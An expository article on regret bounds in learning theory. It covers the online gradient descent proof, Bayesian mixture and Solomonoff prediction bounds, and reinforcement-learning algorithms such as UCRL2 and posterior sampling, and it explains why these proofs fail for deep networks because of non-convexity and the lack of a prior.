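# Regret bounds for deep learning: what can be proved about trained networks, and why idealised agents are easier

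## What is a regret bound, and what does it promise?

A regret bound is a proven limit on how much worse a learning algorithm does, over a run of predictions or decisions, than the best fixed alternative would have done on the same run. Such bounds are routine for simple learners and for idealised ones that follow an exact mathematical rule, but scarce for deep neural networks, the programs behind modern AI systems, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training. People concerned with AI safety would like bounds for deep networks too, because a theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tested.

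### The definition

*Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) introduces regret with a guessing game. In each round, an adversary secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, and the learner's loss is the squared difference. ("Adversary" is the field's word for whatever produces the data, hostile or not.) Total loss alone would be a poor score because some sequences are harder to guess than others. Suppose the adversary draws every number independently from one distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. Even a learner who knew the distribution could do no better than guess its mean every time, with an expected total loss of $\sigma^2 T$ over $T$ rounds, so the fair score is the loss above $\sigma^2 T$. Regret also measures loss above a benchmark, but it makes no assumption about where the numbers come from. Its benchmark is the total loss of the single fixed guess that would have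 done best on the sequence that actually occurred.

In general the learner picks a point $w_t$ from a set $W$ in round $t$, a loss function $\ell_t$ then comes to light, and the learner pays $\ell_t(w_t)$. After $T$ rounds the regret is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(w_t) \;-\; \min_{w \in W} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(w).$$

The alternatives in the second term form the comparator class. They may be fixed numbers, settings of a model's weights, or policies for acting. Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than $T$, so the average regret per round, $R_T/T$, goes to zero.

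A natural strategy for the guessing game is to guess the average of the numbers seen so far. Orabona proves that its regret is at most $4 + 4\ln T$ on every possible sequence, which is about 41 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.004 a round. The proof relies only on the fact that the running average moves by an amount of order $1/t$ in round $t$, so a learner one round behind the best guess is never far from it. Future numbers don't have to resemble past ones. The average is the guess that would have done best so far, and choosing the best point so far can fail when the losses are different. Suppose the learner chooses a point between −1 and 1, and its loss is that point times a slope, where the slopes run −0.5, 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. The best point so far then switches from one end of the interval to the other every round, and it is always the worst choice for the next slope. The regret is at least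 $T - 3/2$, although choosing 0 in every round would have given a total loss of 0.

A small regret guarantees good performance only relative to the comparator class. If every spam filter in that class misjudges 30% of the mail, a learner whose average regret is zero may also misjudge 30%. The value of the guarantee therefore depends mostly on the choice of comparator class.

A regret bound's promise also depends on which environments it covers. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, defines regret as the worst case, the largest regret over all the loss sequences that the adversary may choose. Bayesian regret is an average over environments, weighted by a prior that assigns each environment a probability in advance. A low average can hide high regret in an unlikely environment. For example, if the Bayesian regret over 10,000 rounds is 10 and regret is never negative,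 we can conclude only that the regret in an environment with prior probability 1/1,000 is at most 10,000. Losses between 0 and 1 already guarantee that limit.

Orabona traces the idea of regret to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. Savage called the quantity "loss" and thought the name "regret" was too "charged with emotion". James Hannan applied the idea to repeated games in 1957.

### A proof for gradient descent

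The standard example of a regret bound concerns online gradient descent, which Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, introduced for convex losses. A function is convex when its graph curves upwards like a bowl or runs straight, so that a tangent line at any point stays on or below the whole graph. The gradient $g_t$ of the loss at $w_t$ is the list of its slopes, one for each coordinate. The algorithm takes a step of size $\eta$ against the gradient and, if this lands outside $W$, moves to the nearest point of $W$:

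$$w_{t+1} = \Pi_W(w_t - \eta\, g_t).$$

Assume that $W$ is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), that no two of its points lie further apart than $D$, and that no gradient is longer than $G$. Fix any comparator $u$ in $W$ and follow the squared distance from the learner to $u$. Moving to the nearest point of $W$ cannot increase that distance, hence

$$\|w_{t+1}-u\|^2 \;\le\; \|w_t-u\|^2 - 2\eta\,\langle g_t,\, w_t-u\rangle + \eta^2 G^2,$$

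where the angle brackets mean "multiply coordinate by coordinate and add up". Rearranging gives

$$\langle g_t,\, w_t-u\rangle \;\le\; \frac{\|w_t-u\|^2-\|w_{t+1}-u\|^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

Now comes the line that uses the convexity of the loss. Because the tangent at $w_t$ stays below the graph,

$$\ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(u) \;\le\; \langle g_t,\, w_t-u\rangle.$$

Put the last two lines together and add them up over all rounds. The squared distances cancel in pairs, apart from the first, which is at most $D^2$, and the last, which only helps. What remains is

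$$R_T \;\le\; \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2 T}{2}.$$

Decreasing the step size $\eta$ makes the first term larger and the second smaller. Setting $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$ balances them and gives $R_T \le DG\sqrt{T}$.

With $D = G = 1$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the step size is 0.01 and the regret is at most 100, or 0.01 per round. Over a million rounds, the bound on average regret falls to 0.001. Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. A learner that does not know $T$ in advance can shrink its steps as it goes, and Hazan shows that this makes the regret bound only 3/2 times as large.

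Hazan also shows that no algorithm can improve on the order of $DG\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case. The proof sets each coordinate's slope to +1 or −1 by a coin toss in every round, so any learner's expected loss is zero. But some fixed corner of the set will, by luck, have matched the tosses better than average, with an advantage of order $\sqrt{T}$ per coordinate. Guaranteeing a lower order of regret requires extra structure in the losses. For example, if every loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, gradient descent with suitable step sizes has regret of order $\ln T$.

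The proof makes no assumption about how the data arise. The number of coordinates enters only through $D$ and $G$, so a billion adjustable numbers would not be an obstacle in itself. But the proof does rely on convexity, which lets the slope at $w_t$ bound how much lower the loss could be at a comparator, even one far away.

### From regret to performance on new data

Much of what theorists know about deep networks concerns a different setting, in which examples come independently from one fixed but unknown distribution. There, theorists study a predictor's risk, which is its expected loss on a new example. Excess risk is the learned predictor's risk minus the lowest achievable risk, in practice the lowest within some class of predictors. The sample complexity of a problem is the number of examples a learner needs to bring the excess risk below a chosen level with a chosen probability.

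A conversion known as online-to-batch turns a regret bound into a bound on excess risk. Run the online learner once through $T$ independent examples and let $\ell_t$ be the loss on example $t$. The learner settled on $w_t$ before it saw example $t$, so for $w_t$ that example is new data, and the expected loss on it equals the expected risk of $w_t$. Averaging over the rounds and applying the regret bound gives, for every comparator $u$,

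$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{Risk}(w_t)] \;\le\; \mathrm{Risk}(u) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_T]}{T}.$$

This step requires fresh examples but not convexity. On a second pass through the same data, $w_t$ already depends on example $t$, so the equality fails.

The inequality bounds the average risk of $T$ different predictors, but a user wants only one. If the risk is a convex function of $w$, the user can average the points $w_1, \dots, w_T$, because the risk at the average point is at most the average of their risks. Without convexity this can fail, since the midpoint between two good settings may be bad. Orabona gives two alternatives. The user can pick one of the $T$ predictors uniformly at random, so that its expected risk equals the average on the left of the inequality, or hold back half the examples and keep the predictor that does best on them.

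In the example with $D = G = 1$ and 10,000 examples, the expected excess risk is at most 0.01. A guarantee that holds with high probability is looser. For losses between 0 and 1, Orabona's version adds $2\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/T}$ to the bound on the average risk, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. At $\delta = 0.05$ this is about 0.054, five times the regret term. If half the data is held back, the extra term in Orabona's bound is about 0.28 at the same $T$ and $\delta$, for a guarantee with 90% confidence.

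Hazan's derivation of stochastic gradient descent uses convexity twice, once to bound the regret and once to justify averaging the points. Choosing an iterate at random instead of averaging removes only the second use. Anyone with a regret bound for deep networks could therefore convert it directly into an excess-risk bound, but that regret bound is missing. As Orabona remarks, the conversion does not imply that an algorithm with sublinear regret exists for a given problem.

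A generalisation bound, a related but weaker guarantee, limits how far a predictor's loss on new data can exceed its loss on the training data. A predictor that always gives the same answer generalises almost perfectly in this sense, because it does about as badly on new data as on the training data. The bound shows that a predictor is good only if its training loss is also low.

### Deep networks and their training

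A deep network is a chain of simple operations. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers $W_i$, adds a list of numbers $b_i$, and applies a fixed bend $\sigma$ to every entry; a common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative values by zero. In the notation of Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, the output for input $x$ is

$$f(x;w) = \sigma_L\big(W_L\,\sigma_{L-1}(\cdots \sigma_1(W_1x+b_1)\cdots)+b_L\big).$$

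The weights $w$ are all the numbers in the $W_i$ and $b_i$. A network with 100 inputs, two middle layers of 1,000 units each and a single output has about 1.1 million weights.

Training needs a loss that scores the output against the right answer. For a yes-or-no question with the answer $y$ coded as +1 or −1, a common choice is the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-y f(x;w)})$, which is close to zero when the output has the right sign and a large magnitude. Stochastic gradient descent starts from random weights and picks a training example (or a small batch) at random. It computes the gradient of the loss on that example with respect to every weight, moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats. The update has the same form as the one in the proof above.

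The definition of regret therefore applies easily to networks. In *Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control*, Chen, Minasyan and colleagues (2021) consider a network with weights $\theta$ that receives an input $x_t$ in each round and incurs the loss $\ell_t(f(\theta;x_t))$. Their comparator class is the set of networks whose weights lie within a fixed distance of the random starting weights. They assume that the loss is convex in the network's output. However, the proof for gradient descent needs the loss to be convex in the weights, and convexity in the output does not guarantee this because the layers make the output a nonlinear function of the weights.

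Chen and colleagues aim for an agnostic guarantee, which holds however well or badly the best comparator does. Many other results assume a realisable setting, in which the true source of the data is among the learner's hypotheses. For a deep network, this would mean that some setting of the weights reproduces the source exactly. Assuming realisability makes proofs easier, but the assumption can seldom be checked for real-world data.

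### Where the error comes from

Suppose training has produced a network $\hat f$, and let $\bar f$ be some good reference network from the same class. Write $\mathcal{R}$ for the risk and $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}$ for the average loss on the training set. Telgarsky splits the risk of the trained network by adding and subtracting terms:

$$\mathcal{R}(\hat f) = \big[\mathcal{R}(\hat f)-\widehat{\mathcal{R}}(\hat f)\big] + \big[\widehat{\mathcal{R}}(\hat f)-\widehat{\mathcal{R}}(\bar f)\big] + \big[\widehat{\mathcal{R}}(\bar f)-\mathcal{R}(\bar f)\big] + \mathcal{R}(\bar f).$$

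The last term is the approximation error, the lowest risk that any network in the class can achieve. The second bracket is the optimisation error, which is the trained network's training loss minus the reference network's. The first and third brackets make up the estimation error, which arises because a finite sample misrepresents the distribution. Suppose, for example, that the reference network has a risk of 0.05 and a training loss of 0.04, while the trained network has a risk of 0.09 and a training loss of 0.02. Then the estimation error is 0.07 − 0.01 = 0.06, the optimisation error is −0.02, and the approximation error is 0.05. The three errors sum to 0.09, the trained network's risk. Training succeeded, since the trained network has the lower training loss, so its higher risk comes entirely from the sample.

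An excess-risk bound relative to a class limits the sum of the optimisation and estimation errors, but not the approximation error. Enlarging the class can reduce the approximation error, but the class may have to be very large. An elementary construction in Telgarsky's notes approximates a continuous function by cutting the input space into small boxes, and with ten inputs and boxes of side 0.1, it needs about ten billion of them. A larger class can also increase the estimation error. Telgarsky warns that the bounds are often loose and insensitive to the data if the class contains every setting of the weights of a given architecture. The obvious remedy is to restrict the class to networks that gradient descent reaches. But by his account, as of 2021 theorists understood those networks only very near the start of training and very late in it, while practice seemed to lie somewhere between.

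A bound is vacuous if it is true but too loose to exclude anything, like a proof that an error rate is at most 300%. A regret bound that grows sublinearly can still be vacuous. With $D = 1{,}000$, $G = 10$ and losses between 0 and 1, the gradient descent bound $DG\sqrt{T}$ guarantees that regret after 10,000 rounds is at most one million, but regret could never have exceeded 10,000 anyway. The bound excludes nothing until $DG\sqrt{T}$ falls below $T$, which happens after 100 million rounds.

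A bound can also be vacuous because of the benchmark it uses. Orabona's example is a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss on two groups of examples that a straight boundary separates perfectly. Scaling up weights that separate the groups always lowers the loss, so the best comparator lies at infinity, and any bound that contains the distance to it is infinite. Stating the guarantee against every finite comparator $u$ at once avoids this problem. For inputs of length at most 1 and gradient descent started from zero, the expected training loss of the averaged weights is at most the training loss of $u$ plus $(1+\|u\|^2)/(2\sqrt{T})$. This bound is informative whenever some $u$ of moderate length has a low training loss.

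## Why can regret be bounded for idealised agents?

The proof for gradient descent needed convexity because the learner keeps a single point and uses only the slope of the loss there. An idealised Bayesian learner keeps a complete list of hypotheses, weights each one, and uses them all in every prediction. It never has to search for a good hypothesis, and its regret can be bounded in a few lines of algebra.

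### Predicting with a weighted list

Suppose a learner sees symbols $x_1, x_2, \dots$ one at a time and, before each arrives, assigns a probability to every possible next symbol. Its log loss in each round is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the symbol that arrived. The product of these probabilities over the first $n$ rounds is the probability the learner assigned to the whole sequence $x_{1:n}$, so its total log loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

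Every hypothesis $\nu$ on the learner's list $\mathcal{M}$ also gives a probability to each sequence. The Bayesian mixture $\xi$, which Hutter analyses in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, is their weighted average:

$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu\, \nu(x_{1:n}), \qquad w_\nu > 0, \quad \sum_{\nu} w_\nu = 1.$$

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. This property, called dominance, gives $\xi(x_{1:n}) \ge w_\nu\,\nu(x_{1:n})$ for every hypothesis. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides completes the proof:

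$$-\ln \xi(x_{1:n}) \;\le\; -\ln \nu(x_{1:n}) + \ln\frac{1}{w_\nu}.$$

The left side is the learner's total log loss, and the right side is the total log loss of the hypothesis $\nu$ plus a constant. The inequality holds on every sequence and for every $\nu$ on the list, including the one that is best in hindsight. It is therefore a worst-case regret bound that does not grow with $n$.

With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, $\ln(1/w) = \ln 1024 \approx 6.93$, or exactly 10 bits in base 2. The learner's regret is therefore at most 10 bits, whether it has predicted a hundred symbols or a million. Doubling the number of hypotheses adds one bit to this bound.

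In practice the learner predicts one symbol at a time. It averages the hypotheses' predictions using its current weights, and when the symbol arrives it multiplies each weight by

$$\frac{\nu(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})},$$

the probability that the hypothesis gave to the symbol divided by the probability that the mixture gave to it. If a hypothesis said 0.9 where the mixture said 0.45, its weight doubles. With this exact rule, the round-by-round predictions multiply to the weighted average above, and the proof applies to them. A learner that only approximates the rule, such as a network trained to imitate the mixture, needs a separate argument about the approximation error.

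Hutter also derives guarantees that are easier to interpret than log loss, assuming that the true source $\mu$ is on the list. Summed over all rounds, the squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones total at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ in expectation. In the example, the mixture's probability for a given symbol is therefore off by more than 0.1 in at most 693 rounds on average, even if the sequence never ends. If the source is deterministic, the learner makes at most 10 wrong guesses, because it guesses wrong only when the mixture gives the right symbol a probability of at most one half. Each such guess adds at least one bit to the mixture's log loss, which can't exceed 10 bits in total. For some lists of 1,024 hypotheses, 10 errors are unavoidable.

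When the source is random, even a predictor that knows the source's probabilities makes mistakes. If that predictor makes 1,000 errors on average, Hutter's bound implies that the mixture makes at most about 174 more. The limit on extra errors grows with the square root of the informed predictor's errors, so the ratio of the two predictors' total errors tends to 1 as those totals grow. Hutter states a similar bound for any bounded loss, provided that the learner's decisions don't influence which symbols come next.

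### Solomonoff's predictor

In the version of Ray Solomonoff's 1964 proposal that Hutter describes, the list contains every probability distribution that a computer program can generate, and the weight of $\nu$ is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$. With this weight, the dominance proof bounds the regret by $K(\nu)$ bits. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the predictor's excess log loss is at most 1,000 bits, even though the predictor starts with no specific knowledge of that source.

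For deterministic sequences, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) bounds the total error of Solomonoff's predictor, where the error at each step is 1 minus the probability it gave the correct next symbol. Over an endless sequence, the total is at most $K \ln 2$, or 693 if the shortest program for the sequence is 1,000 bits long. Other predictors can still do better on particular sequences. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that a machine that always predicts zero beats Solomonoff's predictor on a sequence of zeros, but the machine's description length limits the margin.

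No program can run this predictor exactly. A program can approximate its probabilities ever more closely, but nobody can specify in advance how close the approximation will be at a given time. The description length depends on the programming language, so a source that needs 1,000 bits in one language may need more in another. A long description also makes the bound uninformative until the sequence is long. Assigning probability 1/2 to each symbol of a binary sequence gives a loss of one bit per symbol, so a bound of a billion bits guarantees no improvement on that strategy until the sequence is more than a billion symbols long.

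### Agents that act

Dominance is not enough for an agent whose actions affect what happens next. Such an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it could predict those results perfectly for ever and still never try the action that yields the most reward. Its regret is therefore the reward the best policy would have collected on its own path, minus the reward the agent collected. The agent must explore to keep this difference small.

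The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has $S$ states, and in each of them the agent chooses one of $A$ actions. The state and the action together fix the probabilities of the next state and of a reward between 0 and 1. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, add a third quantity, the diameter $D$. For every pair of states, take the average number of steps that the fastest policy needs to get from one to the other; $D$ is the largest of these averages. Their algorithm, UCRL2, knows the states and actions but neither the probabilities nor the rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its regret after $T$ steps is at most

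$$34\, D S \sqrt{A\,T \ln(T/\delta)}.$$

UCRL2 follows a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty. It uses its counts of past transitions and rewards to determine which MDPs are statistically plausible. It then picks the plausible MDP with the highest achievable average reward and follows that MDP's optimal policy. It recomputes the policy when the number of times it has taken some action in some state has doubled since the last update.

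The true MDP is very probably among the plausible ones. If it is, the reward predicted by the optimistic MDP is at least as high as the best policy can achieve in the true MDP, up to a small computational error. The agent's regret is therefore at most the gap between the predicted reward and the reward it receives, both of which it can observe. When the optimistic MDP is wrong, the agent may lose reward, but it also collects data that corrects the error. After $N$ visits to a state and action, the error in the transition probabilities is of order $\sqrt{S/N}$. Each unit of error adds at most about $D$ to the regret, because an agent that lands in a bad state can reach a good one within $D$ steps on average. Adding $D\sqrt{S/N}$ over all visits gives $D\sqrt{S}\cdot\sqrt{SAT} = DS\sqrt{AT}$, apart from the logarithm.

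Jaksch and colleagues also prove a worst-case lower bound. For every algorithm there is an MDP with the given $S$, $A$ and $D$ on which its expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$, once these numbers are large enough. The upper and lower bounds can be far apart in practice. With 10 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 20 and $\delta = 0.05$, the upper bound is vacuous for the first 12 billion steps, at which point the lower bound is only about 74,000. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) narrows the gap with a polynomial-time algorithm whose regret is of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}\cdot SAT}$, up to logarithmic factors. Here $\mathrm{sp}$ is the largest difference that the starting state makes to long-run total reward under the best policy, and it never exceeds $D$.

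Posterior sampling explores without optimism. The agent begins with a prior over MDPs and acts in episodes of fixed length $H$. At the start of each episode, it updates the prior on everything it has seen, draws one MDP from the posterior, and follows that MDP's optimal policy until the episode ends. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) proves that, for any prior, the agent's Bayesian regret over $T$ steps is at most of order $HS\sqrt{AT\ln(SAT)}$.

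The central observation is that, given the history so far, the true MDP and the sampled one have the same probability distribution. The best achievable reward therefore has the same expected value in both, although the agent can compute it only for the sampled MDP. Substituting the sampled MDP's best reward for the true one's makes the expected regret equal to the expected difference between the chosen policy's reward in the sampled MDP and its reward in the true MDP. This difference shrinks as the agent gathers data about the states it visits.

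In *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, Osband and Van Roy (2016) improved the bound to order $H\sqrt{SAT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and found that posterior sampling did far better than UCRL2 in simulations. However, the guarantee is of a weaker kind than UCRL2's because it holds only on average over the prior, and the substitution is valid only if the true MDP is drawn from that same prior.

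### Traps and passwords

The finite diameter in the UCRL2 bound excludes traps, which are states that the agent can never leave and that force permanent loss. Suppose an agent faces two doors. In one environment, the left door leads to a reward of −1 per round for ever and the right door to +1. In the other, the doors are swapped. An agent that chooses the left door with probability $p$ has an expected regret of about $2pT$ in the first environment and $2(1-p)T$ in the second. The larger of these is at least $T$ for every $p$. The agent learns which environment it is in only after it has gone through a door. If the two environments are equally likely, its Bayesian regret is also $T$.

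The example rules out a regret bound for Hutter's AIXI, the best-known idealised agent. AIXI extends Solomonoff's predictor to acting. It weights all computable environments by their simplicity and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward under that mixture. By definition, no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior. But the mixture includes both two-door environments, since short programs can generate them, and no agent can have sublinear regret in both because the comparator is given the right door and an agent has no safe way to learn which one it is.

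Less severe obstacles can weaken regret bounds without ruling them out. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) examines environments in which some states may be unreachable. In one version of its example, an action leads with a small probability $\varepsilon$ to a better state, where the average reward is 1. In the other, that state is unreachable and the best average reward is 1/2. An agent without prior knowledge can't tell how long to keep trying the action, so no efficient learner can achieve logarithmic regret when the state is unreachable, although regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ remains possible.

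Even without traps, a simple environment can be very slow to learn. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Israel, gives the example of a password game. The agent types a password of, say, 40 binary digits, one digit per step. If the password is correct, the agent enters a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it chooses to stay. Every other state gives a reward of 0. If the password is wrong, the agent returns to the start.

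This game has a short description, consisting of its rules and 40 bits for the password. Nothing in it is irreversible, and an agent can get from any state to any other in fewer than 80 steps. Even so, no regret bound can grow only polynomially with the description length and the diameter, because the agent has no better method than trying the $2^{40}$ passwords one after another, which takes about 22 trillion steps on average. The UCRL2 bound still holds, but it grows in proportion to the number of states, and this game has $2^{40}$ of them, about 1.1 trillion.

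The same game shows that regret can be much smaller for prediction than for action. A Bayesian mixture over all the passwords that only predicts whether each attempt will succeed has a regret of at most 40 bits. It predicts failure with near certainty before every failed attempt, so it loses almost nothing on each one. The agent that makes the attempts loses one unit of reward for nearly every step of the search.

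### When the truth is not on the list

UCRL2 and posterior sampling also assume that the true environment is on the list (the realisable setting). For a prediction problem, the dominance inequality holds without this assumption, because it compares the mixture only with the hypotheses on the list. But then a small regret no longer means that the predictions are accurate. Suppose a coin lands heads half the time, and the closest hypothesis on the list puts heads at 60%. That hypothesis loses about 0.02 per toss compared with the truth, or about 204 over 10,000 tosses, and the total keeps growing. Hutter extends his bound to cases where the truth is not on the list only when the nearest hypothesis's total discrepancy from the truth stays bounded over the whole sequence, which it doesn't here.

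An agent in the physical world can hardly avoid the problem, because it has to compute with its hypotheses and the world that contains it is far more complex than it is. Even AIXI's enormous list of hypotheses omits some environments. AIXI is not computable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is not on the first one's list.

Kosoy's response, which she calls infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define a model $M$ that assigns to each action $a$ a set $M(a)$ of probability distributions over what the agent may observe. In each round, nature can choose any distribution from the set, and it may choose adversarially and in response to everything the agent has done. In one of their examples, a household robot, fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects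 it handles fairly well, but the model only sets limits on how the people around it behave. A model is true if nature always chooses from its sets, and several models can be true at once.

Regret needs a new benchmark in this setting. Each action has a guaranteed value, which is the lowest expected reward that any distribution in $M(a)$ allows. Appel and Kosoy compare the agent with the action that has the highest guaranteed value:

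$$\mathrm{Reg}(M,T) = \max_{\text{nature obeys } M}\Big( T\cdot\max_a \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\Big]\Big).$$

If the model guarantees that the motorway gets a taxi to its destination on time on at least 70% of days, the benchmark is 0.7 a day. A driver who takes the motorway and arrives on time on 80% of days has negative regret. But the driver may miss a back road that gets the taxi there on time on 95% of days if no true model on the list guarantees it. Appel and Kosoy chose this weaker benchmark because, for some problems of this kind, regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

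Their algorithm learns by running a prediction market. Each model on a finite list $\mathcal{H}$ has a bettor, who bets against the market's odds whenever they contradict the model. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A true model's bettor reliably profits while the odds are inaccurate, but can never hold more than the total wealth, so the total inaccuracy is limited. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is at most $\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)$, which is about 10.6 for 1,024 models and $\delta = 0.05$. This bound is close in form to the $\ln(1/w)$ of the dominance proof, but it uses a different measure of distance between predictions. Another bettor profits whenever the market predicts more reward than the agent receives, which keeps the odds from being too optimistic.

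The decision-estimation coefficient connects the accuracy of an agent's predictions to its regret. Roughly, it measures how much reward per round the agent may have to give up because its data can't yet distinguish between models with different best actions. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to the permitted prediction error $\varepsilon$, regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can achieve regret of order $T^p$ with $p$ below 1. Between these cases, there is a gap between the upper and lower bounds. For example, when the coefficient shrinks like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, the upper bound on regret grows like $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound like $T^{1/2}$.

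For MDPs with set-valued transitions, Appel and Kosoy obtain a regret of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ over $T$ episodes of length $H$, again up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$. The new bound assumes that every model permits at least one behaviour of nature under which the expected reward remaining in an episode never exceeds 1, and that the agent starts afresh in every episode, so a mistake can't spoil all the later ones. In the general theory, a true model's guarantee must likewise hold in every round, whatever the agent has done before. The results therefore relax realisability but do not solve the problem of traps. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret that grows like $\sqrt{T}$.

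### What the successful proofs use

The proofs for Bayesian mixtures, UCRL2, posterior sampling and set-valued models draw on much the same ingredients:

- An explicit hypothesis class. Someone writes down in advance which sources or environments the learner considers, whether as a list of 1,024 forecasters or as all MDPs with $S$ states and $A$ actions.
- A known prior weight. The regret of a mixture depends on the true hypothesis only through $\ln(1/w)$, and posterior sampling needs a prior that matches how nature picks the environment. UCRL2 does without a prior, but its bound contains the size of the class through $S$ and $A$.
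- An exact update. The mixture multiplies its weights by the right ratios, posterior sampling draws from the true posterior, and UCRL2 keeps exact counts from which known statistical error limits follow.
- An optimum that the learner can compute or the proof can assume. UCRL2 and posterior sampling solve an MDP for its best policy (in UCRL2's case almost exactly), and Appel and Kosoy assume an exact solution to a minimisation problem in every round, however long it takes to find.

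## Why do the same proofs fail for deep networks?

Training a deep network does not meet the assumptions of these proofs. The architecture defines a class of hypotheses, one for each setting of the weights, but the class is enormous and has no prior. Gradient descent keeps a single hypothesis instead of updating a weighted list of them, and no known algorithm finds the best hypothesis in the class efficiently. The regret proof for gradient descent needs neither a list nor a prior, but it requires a convex loss, and a deep network's loss is generally not convex in its weights.

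### The line that needs convexity

Even a network with two weights in a chain, $f(x) = abx$, can have a loss that isn't convex. Suppose the only example is $x = 1$ with the right answer 1, and the loss is the squared error, $(ab-1)^2$. The loss is 0 at both $(a,b) = (1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, but it is 1 halfway between them, at $(0,0)$, and a convex function can't rise between two of its lowest points.

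The proof breaks at the line

$$\ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(u) \;\le\; \langle g_t,\, w_t-u\rangle.$$

At $w_t = (0,0)$ both slopes are zero, so the right side is 0 for every comparator $u$, but for $u = (1,1)$ the left side is 1. Gradient descent that starts at $(0,0)$ never moves, so its regret grows by 1 in every round.

The rest of the proof doesn't require convex losses. If the weights stay in a convex set of diameter $D$ and no gradient is longer than $G$, the same step size as before keeps the sum of the right sides below $DG\sqrt{T}$. But this sum measures how much the learner would gain by moving to $u$ if each loss were linear, with the gradient it has at $w_t$. Without convexity, we can't infer anything from it about the actual loss at $u$.

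Starting from random weights avoids the point $(0,0)$ but does not make the loss convex. Swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, gives a different setting of the weights that computes the same function, but the average of the two settings usually computes a different function. The nonlinear functions between layers make the loss more irregular still. He and Tao (2020) note in *Recent advances in deep learning theory* that the established guarantees for convex optimisation no longer apply.

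### No prior, and too many hypotheses

The Bayesian proof does not need convexity. Its regret bound is $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the comparator, but nobody has assigned prior weights to the networks that an architecture can express. Random initialisation defines a probability distribution over networks, but gradient descent doesn't update that distribution by Bayes' rule. Training starts from one network drawn from the distribution and adjusts that network's parameters.

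A theorist can still choose a prior for the analysis. Suppose a network has one million 32-bit weights, so there are at most $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ different networks, and each gets equal prior probability. The dominance proof then bounds the regret of an ideal mixture of these networks at 32 million bits. That is far more than the total log loss from guessing uniformly on 50,000 images in ten categories, which is about 166,000 bits.

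The corresponding generalisation bound is just as uninformative. For a single network that someone fixed before drawing the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the risk exceeds the training loss by more than $\varepsilon$. With $n$ independent examples and losses between 0 and 1, that chance is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Training picks a network after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for every network that training might pick. The union bound achieves this by adding up the failure probabilities of all $|\mathcal{H}|$ networks in the class. Setting the total equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $h$ in the class,

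$$\mathrm{Risk}(h) - \widehat{\mathrm{Risk}}(h) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{Risk}}$ is the training loss. Here $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ is about 22.2 million. With 50,000 examples, the right side is $\sqrt{222}$, or about 15, although an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound excludes nothing until there are 11 million examples, and bringing it down to 0.1 takes 1.1 billion.

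Counting settings of the weights is crude because many settings compute the same function. The VC dimension avoids this problem because it is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. But He and Tao report that the known upper limits on the VC dimension of networks also grow with the number of weights, and that the resulting bounds can be larger than the highest possible loss.

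Unequal prior weights can tighten the bound. If the prior gives network $h$ the weight $w_h$, the same argument gives a bound with $\ln(1/w_h)$ in place of $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$. For the bound to be 0.1 at 50,000 examples, $\ln(1/w_h)$ must be about 1,000, which corresponds to describing the network in roughly 1,400 bits instead of 32 million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that refinements of this idea have produced non-vacuous bounds for some small trained networks.

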